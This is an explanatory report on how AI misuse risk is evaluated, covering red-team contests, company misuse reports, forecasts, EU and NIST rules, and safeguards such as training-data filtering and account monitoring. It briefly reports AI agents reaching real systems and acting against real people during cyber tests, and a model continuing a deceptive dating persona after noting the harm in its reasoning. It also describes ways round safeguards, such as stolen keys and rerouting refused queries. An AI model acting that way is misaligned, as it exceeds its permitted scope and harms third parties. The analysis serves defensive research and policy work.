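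Safeguards can change much faster than a model's capabilities. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test vary from day to day, and treats this as evidence that companies keep modifying their safeguards. A score from last month may therefore not apply to the safeguards now in place. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

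### When the task is only a substitute

Testers use proxy tasks, harmless substitutes that require similar skills, because they can't let volunteers make a dangerous virus or defraud an elderly person. NIST advises making the proxy at least as easy as the real task. If a capable red team fails at an easier task, it would probably have failed at the real one too.

Success at an easy proxy doesn't prove that the real task is possible. If the proxy is accidentally harder than the real task, failure doesn't show that the model would fail the real task either. For example, Cybench's hacking puzzles might be harder than the attack a criminal needs, which could be as simple as trying a stolen password.

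A proxy task can also be easier than real misuse in one respect and harder in another. Hong and colleagues simplified the DNA task, but their participants had only eight weeks and could not ask other people for help or study outside the sessions. A real misuser may have a year to work and help from a friend with a biology degree.

### Red teams and real misusers

A red team can be weaker than the people it imitates because it has a deadline and usually stays within the law. NIST suggests making up for this by giving the team more access than those people would have, or by dividing a complex task into parts. If a gap remains, evaluators should allow for it when they interpret the result.

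The red team can also be more capable than the attackers it represents. Specialists may succeed at something that few criminals could do, and a developer that treats every such success as a danger may restrict a useful product for little benefit. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get models to misbehave. About 2.8% of the attempts worked, and only 1,179 participants, roughly a quarter, ever succeeded.

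The average participant reasonably represents a lone amateur. But the best participants may matter more, because once someone publishes a method that works, everyone who reads it gains some of the expert's skill. NIST therefore tells developers to consider what information about bypassing a safeguard may become public, and how quickly they could respond.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarks partly because red-teamers adapt to the model's replies. This helps them find unexpected problems, but it makes their results hard to compare because two teams may try quite different things.

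### Ethical limits on realism

Testers can't simply make a trial more realistic, as the voice fraud scenario shows. Grandparents who agree to take part will expect a suspicious call and may be harder to fool. If researchers don't tell the grandparents about the trial, the calls will frighten hundreds of people with false news of an accident. Researchers could ask months ahead for consent to an unspecified test of phone behaviour and stop each call before any money moves, but the calls would still cause some distress.

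Tests of AI agents can harm outsiders even when the testers intend to use only simulated targets. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. In a routine cyber test by the AI Security Institute, agents also took sustained action against real people and organisations.

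Cutting the agents off from the internet prevents most of this, but it also removes tools and information that a misuser's agent would have. Accidents in more realistic tests also more closely resemble real crimes.

### Results go out of date

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. At the faster rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, and newer models have since exceeded the projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

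The laboratory trial's results are more likely to be out of date than those of the other tests because the trial took so long. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. By December 2026, most of the models their participants used were at least 16 months old. Only another trial would show how much more a novice could now do in a laboratory, since progress in cyber capabilities is no guide to that. Developers can repeat a set of requests on every new model version because it takes far less time, but it measures much less.

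Negative results become outdated sooner than positive ones. If a model can already do something dangerous, its successors probably can too, but a failure is weak evidence about what the next model could do, or the same model with better tools and more computing power. A developer that relies on a negative result could decide in advance what would require a new test, such as a new model, a published way around its safeguards, or a competitor's success at the same task.

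## What misuse has been observed, and had it been foreseen?

AI companies can see some of the misuse of their products, and several publish what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the misuse in it resembles something forecasters had described by 2020. The report is much better evidence of which kinds of misuse occur than of how common each kind is.

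### Seven areas of harm

Anthropic sorts its cases into seven areas. The counts below include every case that has its own description and every AI laboratory that Anthropic accuses of copying its models.

| Area | Cases | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 5 | Suspected members of the ShinyHunters group stole companies' data and demanded payment |
| Influence operations | 9 | A Russian speaker produced daily propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic |
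| Surveillance | 10 | A Chinese operator tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria |
| Scams and fraud | 1 | An app studio filled its dating apps with AI personas |
| Biological misuse | 5 | A researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | A group in northern Yemen developed guidance software for a rocket, which apparently failed its test |
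| Illicit distillation | 7 | Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning to train its own models |

Those observed misusing AI include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. Most were customers, often using false identities or going through resellers. Others used stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. One attacker used a victim's key to run further attacks for about three weeks. A stolen key also helps hide the attacker, because the activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner.

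The biological cases are hard to classify. Misuse requires an intention to harm, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended any. The bird flu research could help to identify a dangerous strain early or to create one. The scientists did get around Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use Claude, so their work would probably count as unauthorised use under NIST's draft.

Illicit distillation, or training a model on another's answers without permission, mainly harms the model's owner, so it is closer to an extraction attack than to misuse. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's distillation campaign involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, the largest Anthropic has measured. Distillation can also harm third parties. Anthropic accuses two other laboratories, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude, including some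 that contained passwords and internal company documents, and saving the answers for training. Anthropic competes with all three laboratories, so evidence from another source would be useful.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic describes uplift as how much more harm a misuser caused with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. As an example of speed, the attacker in one ShinyHunters intrusion needed about three hours to get from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems. As an example of scale, the attackers in another broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Depth seems to mean how far AI helps a misuser get into a target or an unfamiliar skill. For example, the operator who approached people in Syria knew no Arabic, and Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect.

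These are informed judgements made without a comparison group. The laboratory trial with novices had one, because half the participants worked without AI. Investigators have no record of the same ShinyHunters affiliate breaking into the same company without Claude, so they have to compare the case with what such work used to require.

In some cases, AI added little. Anthropic's filters blocked the bird flu researcher from getting help from its stronger models, and the company estimates that the weaker ones provided mainly clerical help. The researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with the weaker models, so heavy use is poor evidence of large uplift.

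### A surveillance platform in Mali

One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, built a national surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic says the platform, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice when they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings.

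Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and the consultant designed the platform to get around that requirement. Its check for a warrant is off by default. An intelligence officer can enter any phone number, and a language model writes a dossier on the person who uses that number.

The platform puts phone users at risk, especially the government's critics. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists. Anthropic doesn't connect any particular arrest with the platform.

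Claude designed and wrote software. A different model, which runs on local computers, produces the dossiers, so the intelligence service no longer needs Claude. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the development work but left the platform running.

Testing whether Claude would compile a dossier on a journalist would not have revealed this misuse. A similar problem appeared in Iran, where two security units used Claude to build surveillance tools. Claude refused their explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of their requests for software.

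### Dating apps with AI personas

In the only fraud case, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States and advertised them as entirely human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins to keep chatting once their allowance ran out.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to message users, video call them and follow them on social media. These workers did what Claude couldn't and made the whole app more believable. The studio accessed Claude through resellers and used other companies' models to create pictures and suggest replies for the workers to send.

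The personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or about 170,000 a day. Writing that many by hand would have taken around 350 people, each writing one message a minute for eight hours every day. This is a large uplift in scale, but the marginal risk from Claude may have been much smaller, because the studio already used several AI providers and could presumably have given the conversations to another one.

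Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed that the user was paying to talk to a machine advertised as human. In a few cases, including some where users disclosed serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. Anthropic does not say how much money users lost.

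### Seventy fake newsrooms

LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, used a Claude account to run about 70 fake news sites. It invented the journalists, paired each site with an account on X, and added more than 250 accounts to comment on the articles. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism. Sometimes it gave the same story opposite political slants for different audiences. The targets included readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic thinks the agency worked for paying clients, who may have had an interest in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, but could not identify them.

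Hardly anyone seems to have read the articles. Anthropic measures the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One means the material stayed within one community on one platform. The fake newsrooms were in Category Two, because they used several platforms but had no visible effect beyond their own accounts. The Central African radio operation reached Category Four, and a real station broadcast its material every day.

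The agency therefore produced a great deal of content but gained very little influence. Readers who found the sites were deceived, and the network might have built an audience if Anthropic had left it alone. But an evaluator who measured uplift in articles per day would have overestimated the harm.

### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has found a more successful operation in which AI wrote less of the published material. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the company rated the Russian campaign Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

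The Russian operators ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center. Its Latin American employees apparently did genuine research without knowing who employed them, and most of what the centre published seems to have been their work (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but according to Bot Mutiny, they mainly used it to write internal reports for a superior.

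OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) also found that misusers typically combine AI with older methods, such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* described accounts linked to Poipet in Cambodia, where criminals used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and impersonating the police.

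Google's recent reports concentrate on computer attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes a move from simple prompting towards groups of AI agents that work with little supervision. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* covers an earlier case in which a criminal planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of login details in under six hours. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google's researchers saw this as part of a gradual change in which attacks are not yet fully autonomous.

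Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reported another first, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that the company believes AI helped develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks that finding it first may have prevented this.

Anthropic also reports attacks by teams of AI agents, with people still choosing the targets and deciding how to make money from the results. The companies' findings agree, which is useful evidence, but the companies don't work in isolation, since a tip from OpenAI led to one of Anthropic's influence cases.

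### What the companies don't see

A company sees misuse only on its own service, catches some of it, and publishes the cases it considers important. Anthropic says its published cases are unusually notable and novel, and "aren't typical misuse".

Suppose 10,000 fraud gangs and 50 state surveillance units use AI, and a fifth of each use one company's model. If the company catches half of those 2,000 gangs and 10 units, it finds 1,000 gangs and 5 units. It might publish one fraud case that it finds interesting and all five surveillance cases. A reader would then see five times as many surveillance cases as fraud cases, although the gangs outnumber the units by 200 to 1.

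Something like this may explain why only one of Anthropic's 43 cases involves fraud. Three of the eight case studies listed in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are about scams. Different kinds of people may misuse the two companies' models, but the companies may also have made different choices about what to publish.

The report's many Chinese, Russian and Iranian cases also aren't evidence that those countries account for most misuse. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in any of the three, so a user there is already breaking a rule, and that gives investigators a reason to look more closely. A customer in a permitted country who does similar work under their own name may attract less attention.

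Good safeguards can also push misuse to places where the developer can't see it. Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and one from another American company. In one of the biological cases, a platform for researchers sent more permissive models the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable except for one distillation case. Fable's safeguards are probably part of the reason, but some of the misuse moved to other models.

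Two of the six kinds of misuser, the insider and the owner, are nearly absent from these reports. This is because developers usually see nothing once somebody runs a model on their own computer, and companies have little reason to publicise misuse by their own staff or by clients whose projects they approved.

A count of everything in a defined group would be more informative than a selection of cases, and Anthropic gives one such count. It searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even this count omits the researchers whom Anthropic failed to link to an institution.

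Outside evidence can confirm that a case is real. In 2023, Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, described the surveillance company S2T's products, using a brochure from leaked Colombian military files. In 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a system with closely matching features. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project on Russian mercenaries, investigated the Central African radio station and gave Anthropic the tip that exposed the operation there. In another of Anthropic's cases, Russian spies infected the devices of hotel guests, and Microsoft separately described their method.

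Independent sources also have gaps. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies heavily on news reports, so it will tend to miss victims who never learn that AI was involved or are too embarrassed to talk to a journalist. The Binance theft of October 2026 came to light because the company lost $6.3 billion, and the uncrewed smuggling boat came to light because a navy found it. But a user of the dating apps who spent $50 on coins may never know there was anything to report. Combining the sources helps find more kinds of misuse, but adding up their cases wouldn't produce a crime rate.

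### Ten forecasts

The table compares these events with the six crimes that the University College London workshop placed in its highest group, and with five scenarios from the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues. The five were chosen from the many in that report because the companies' evidence has some bearing on them, so they aren't a fair sample. Tailored phishing was in both forecasts, so the table covers ten distinct crimes and scenarios.

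| Forecast | Year | Result by December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing | 2018, 2020 | Occurred | Russian spies used AI to research targets and run phishing campaigns |
| Automated analysis of surveillance data | 2018 | Occurred | Mali's platform writes a dossier on any phone number |
| Automated discovery of software flaws | 2018 | Occurred | A Chinese group's AI agents found over a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month |
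| Copying a model by querying it | 2018 | Occurred | Anthropic accuses seven laboratories of distillation |
| Attack by a large drone swarm | 2018 | No attack in these reports | A Russian team developed swarm software and tested it in simulation |
| Fake audio and video | 2020 | Occurred | An Iranian propagandist cloned three writers' voices |
| AI-written fake news | 2020 | Occurred | LKM published thousands of articles |
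| Large-scale blackmail | 2020 | Occurred in another form | ShinyHunters extorted companies, where the workshop had individuals in mind |
| Disruption of AI-controlled systems | 2020 | Occurred in another form | A criminal tricked an AI company's test system into revealing its keys |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | 2020 | No case in these reports | None |

Six of the ten have occurred, two have occurred in another form, and the reports contain no case of the other two. A stricter reader could classify some of these differently. For example, workshop participants were worried about the disruption of things like power supplies, and stealing a company's keys falls far short of causing a blackout.

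Neither forecast described some of the misuse that has been observed, such as criminals stealing access to an AI system and running their attacks on the victim's account. In 2018, there was hardly a market for such access, because ordinary companies didn't yet rent general-purpose models.

The forecasters also paid little attention to office work, which a panel looking for frightening uses of AI is unlikely to suggest. The Russian speaker in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the president, to score the staff's articles and to recommend whom to dismiss. An Emirati operation used Claude to write testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. The 2018 report came fairly close to predicting this kind of use when it suggested that criminals would automate routine tasks such as negotiating with ransomware victims.

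AI-assisted stalking now looks more serious than it did to the workshop, which ranked it near the bottom because it supposedly couldn't be done at scale. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacker used Claude to build a search engine from stolen records, with tens of millions of rows of data. Anthropic says one person built all of it. Anyone who found the site could search by name for people linked to a particular political movement. The site does much of a stalker's research for thousands of possible victims at once, though this isn't stalking in itself.

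### Judging the forecasters

Six out of ten is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who had predicted only that criminals and governments would use AI for what they already did would have been right about most of the same cases. The prediction of "AI-written fake news" was also very hard to get wrong, since a single article would have confirmed it. The forecasters deserve more credit for predicting that models would be copied, which in 2018 was mainly a research topic.

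Timing also makes the forecasts harder to score. The 2018 report covered about five years, to early 2023, but nearly all the evidence in the table is from 2025 and 2026. Some of these misuses certainly began earlier, but the companies' latest reports can't establish when. The workshop covered the 15 years from 2019, so its forecast about driverless vehicles could still prove right by 2034.

The evidence also depends on who collects it. A company that sells a language model can discover fake news much more easily than a car used as a weapon. Investigators have read the same forecasts as everyone else, and they are more likely to find what they are looking for. Both effects make predictions about text and code look more accurate than predictions about machines.

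The tally also doesn't measure harm. The 2020 participants ranked AI-written fake news in their highest group. People misusing AI have since produced it in large quantities, but Anthropic found that most of the influence material it discovered drew little or no genuine response. The participants correctly predicted that this misuse would happen, but whether they ranked it correctly is still debatable.

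The comparison is more useful for testing the forecasts' coverage than for judging the forecasters' skill. An evaluator who had used the two forecasts as a checklist would have been at least roughly prepared for most of the cases in the September report, but would have missed the stolen keys and the paperwork. Judging skill would require dated predictions with probabilities, such as a 40% chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI company will report a fraud in which AI personas talked to more than 100,000 people.

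### Revising one scenario

If a developer's list already includes a romance scam in which a fraudster uses a chatbot to write to lonely people, the dating apps are a reason to rewrite that scenario. The table uses the four parts of NIST's threat profile.

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One fraudster with an account | An app studio with staff, paid helpers and access through resellers |
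| Tasks | Find victims, write messages, ask for money | Get apps past the app stores' checks, run thousands of personas, hire people for video calls, sell coins |
| The model's relevance | Writes better messages | Holds most of the conversations by itself |
| Harm | A few victims lose large sums | Thousands of victims make small payments and confide in a machine |

Under the old scenario, testers would have asked the model for a deceitful love letter and checked whether it refused. That test is nearly useless here, because the studio's instructions looked like those of a legitimate companion app. Testers could instead set up 100 accounts with similar instructions, have simulated users talk to the personas, and measure how long the company's monitoring takes to connect the accounts. They should also include some legitimate companion apps, to see how many the monitoring would wrongly close.

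People who suspect a fake profile are commonly advised to ask for a video call, but the studio employed real people to answer. In the revised scenario, the developer should therefore also stop counting a video call as a reliable defence.

One case shows that the new version is possible, but not that it is common. The developer should keep the lone fraudster on the list, since that fraud still works and a company that publishes only novel cases would have little reason to mention it. It should also keep the driverless vehicle scenario if it is still plausible, because the lack of a case in a chatbot company's records is very weak evidence that nobody will try it.

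## Who should evaluate misuse, and what can be done about it?

Rewriting the romance scam scenario and testing it on 100 accounts would take a developer time and money, and some people would say it isn't the developer's job. Misuse depends on people and circumstances outside the system. People can misuse almost anything, including kitchen knives and email, and the state is normally responsible for catching those who do. On this view, a security evaluation should look for weaknesses in the system and leave criminals to the police.

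### The case for leaving misuse out

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make the best case for this view. They argue that whether a request is safe usually depends on context that the model doesn't have access to. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email with a malicious attachment or a link to a malicious webpage, and the fraudster doesn't need to show the model either one. A model therefore can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write any emails at all.

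Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem elsewhere. Someone developing a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary biology. A propagandist could have a model summarise true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

They still want defences against misuse, but mostly where the harm arrives, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. Since people can always misuse a model, red teams would warn defenders about what adversaries can newly do instead of testing whether misuse is possible. Outsiders would lead this work, because a developer that finds a misuse it can't prevent has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a dangerous product, which gives it a reason not to look.

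Some of the misuse observed in 2026 supports their argument. The consultant in Bamako mostly asked Claude for software, and the dating apps' instructions looked like those of any companion app. But AI agents have weakened the argument in one respect. An agent that spends 15 hours breaking into a company's network is exposed to most of the crime, rather than the very small part visible to a model that writes one email. The agent may still be unable to determine whether the company hired the user to test its security.

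### Where the developer is better placed than the police

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. There are at least three reasons to give developers part of the work.

Designers can sometimes remove a harmful option with little effect on honest users. Many colour photocopiers are built not to copy banknotes, which works because hardly anyone has a good reason to copy one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whoever asks for it. They also consider it reasonable for a developer to refuse all requests for nude images, even though some are legitimate, because users lose much less than they would if a model refused to write emails.

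Some harms are irreversible. The police mostly act after a crime, which is tolerable when a bank can return stolen money but not when the crime starts a pandemic. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* distinguishes limits on harmful capabilities from measures that reduce the harm or respond to it later. Limits on capabilities are easiest to justify when the harm could be severe, other measures are too weak, and the limit affects few honest users.

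Only the company that runs a model sees what its customers ask for. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a safety advantage of closed models. An investigator can read hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with an attack that has already happened, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

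They also refer to the legal principle of the least cost avoider, which assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. Suppose scams using cloned voices cost grandparents $3 million a year, and the voice company could prevent half of that with a consent check costing $200,000. If the police would have to spend $2 million to prevent as much, the company should act. But if most fraudsters would switch to a free model, the check might prevent only $100,000 of fraud and cost more than it saved.

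### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up text of the current EU AI Act. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means using a system against its intended purpose in a way that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design and development or by giving users technical information, so companies aren't expected to prevent every misuse.

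The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing loan applicants and identifying people remotely by their faces. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because a fraudster could use it.

Providers don't have to meet these requirements yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for most listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

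The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), created a narrower rule about foreseeable misuse that already applies. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if all of these are true:

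- such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result
- a user can get them without significant technical modification
- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that people observe or report

Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The regulation's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. An evaluator could test all of these, so here the law makes misuse a proper subject for an evaluation. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

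Before the amendment passed, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. The final rule is similar but adds the duty to correct misuse. It takes account of how the provider released the system, since the developer of an open model can't recall the copies.

The ban also applies to organisations that use AI to make the images. It doesn't apply to purely personal use, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes it (the definition is reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). A private person who makes such an image would be subject to other laws.

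The Act's definition of misuse has a gap because the provider decides what a system is for. Mali's surveillance platform did what its designer intended, so using it to compile a dossier on a journalist would not be misuse under that definition, even if the Act applied in Mali. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

### Scenarios in the EU's Code of Practice

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. To help companies comply, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk.

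Developers who sign that chapter agree to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, in suitable number and detail, and to use them to model how the risk could lead to harm. They must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. The first three are largely about misuse. State surveillance and fraud with a cloned voice are not on the list, though signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

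A company can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, but only an official harmonised standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

### How NIST divides the work

NIST's draft guidelines on misuse rest partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked five days after the draft came out. Although such guidance is voluntary, Barrett and colleagues point out that insurers or judges may treat compliance with NIST's general AI risk framework as evidence of reasonable care.

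The draft accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor argue. It treats misuse risk as depending on the model, but also on the product built around it, the misuser's motives and resources, and society's defences. It still assigns most of the work to the original developer, who knows the model best and can reduce the risk in every product that others build on it. The last column of this table applies this division of work to the invented voice fraud.

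| Who | Role in NIST's draft | Possible task in the voice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Foresee and measure misuse, add safeguards, monitor and respond | Require proof that the speaker consents |
| Host of downloadable models | Set terms of service, look for evidence of misuse and report it | Remove models that advertise cloning without consent |
| Deployer or app maker | Use the developer's information to manage the risks of its own product | Limit how many voices one account can copy |
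| Outside evaluator | Check the developer's work and help to set standards | Try to clone voices without consent |
| Government | Enforce the law and strengthen society's defences | Prosecute fraudsters and warn grandparents |

NIST also gives roles to cloud companies, app stores, researchers and the public. With so many participants, each could assume another has dealt with the problem. For example, an app maker may rely on a developer's tests even though the developer never saw the app. In its 2024 response to the first draft, *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the Center for Data Innovation asked for a way to report misuse after release and for separate advice on open and closed models. It also wanted NIST to distinguish predictable risks from those that depend on context.

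Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to avoid bad news, but they can't see customers' requests unless the developer shares them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. A sensible division of the work would have outsiders choose at least some of the scenarios, the developer search its own records for them, and an outsider check the search.

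### Why a remedy for misuse is not a repair

Remedies for misuse often take something useful away from honest users, whereas repairing a weakness to an attack usually does not. For example, honest users lose nothing when a developer stops a face-recognition door from mistaking a stranger in patterned glasses for the director.

The two also differ in who benefits. An attack on the door harms its owner, who therefore has a good reason to pay for the repair. A voice company that checks consent mainly protects grandparents who have never been its customers, and it may lose business to a less careful competitor. This is a reason to have rules as well as voluntary guidance.

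GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey, covers five safeguards at three levels. At the first level, developers can filter the training data or train the finished model to behave differently. At the second, once the model is in use, they can monitor it and control access to it. Evaluations before release form the third level, because they inform the decision on whether and how to release the model. The survey covers weapons and cyberattacks by people outside governments, so it doesn't address misuse by state agencies.

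### Filtering the training data

O'Brien explains that a model trained to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge after someone trains the refusals out. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning it at all.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats, more than ten times the resistance of existing methods that developers apply after the main training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

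The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, so a malicious user with the right documents could get around the filter without retraining the model. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and a larger one may be better at working out what the filter removed.

Filtering training data can't help with a model that already exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filtering as potentially powerful, but warns that experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. Developers can instead try to make a trained model forget specific knowledge, but *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) notes that many such methods only hide it.

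Neither method distinguishes between users, so a vaccine researcher loses the same knowledge as a terrorist. Filtering therefore suits specialised knowledge that few people need. It is nearly useless against fraud, because a model can't learn to write well without also learning how to persuade people.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot quantified the effect of removing dangerous training material as it prepared to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as its most capable open-weight model of that size. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) discusses the decision in the context of growing fears of AI-powered cyberattacks.

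According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point increase, or about a sixth.

Whether this was a large reduction depends on the comparison. The model now fails about twice as many of the test's tasks as it would have otherwise. But it still succeeds at four out of five, and a criminal who fails against one company can try another. Compared with the previous Kimi model, the release gave misusers a much more capable model to download.

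The removal may also be easier to undo than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot removed material only from that later stage, the base model kept whatever it had learned about hacking, and someone with enough computing power could try to restore what was removed.

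Defenders pay for the reduction too, because a company that uses the model to look for flaws in its own software also gets a weaker tool. A developer that kept the weights private could have left the skill in and offered it only to customers it had checked. Moonshot gave up that option when the weights became public on 4 November, a date that Raschka (2026) gives in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

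### Limiting access and watching accounts

Access controls give different users different capabilities. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes that only verified users should get answers that could be either useful or dangerous. A biologist at a known laboratory could then get an answer that the model would refuse to give an anonymous account. Verification supplies some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks.

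Identity checks work only if they tell the provider who is really using the account. Many of the misusers in Anthropic's cases used false identities, stolen keys or resellers. A check still makes it harder to open a new account after a ban, and it gives the police a name to start with. It also excludes some honest people, such as dissidents who can't safely give their names.

Monitoring can detect misuse that no single request reveals, but because misusers are rare, false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a company has a million accounts, of which 200 belong to fraudsters, and its monitoring flags 90% of the fraudsters and one in a thousand honest customers. It will flag 180 fraudsters and about 1,000 honest customers. If the company closes every flagged account, about 85% of the closed accounts will belong to honest customers.

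Human reviewers could correct most of these mistakes, but they would have to read customers' private conversations. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* discusses this loss of privacy and concludes that no available method of preventing misuse is fully reliable.

### Limits built into products, and declining to release

A drone has fewer uses than a chatbot, so its maker can set more precise limits. For example, the maker can program the drone to check its position and not take off near a prison.

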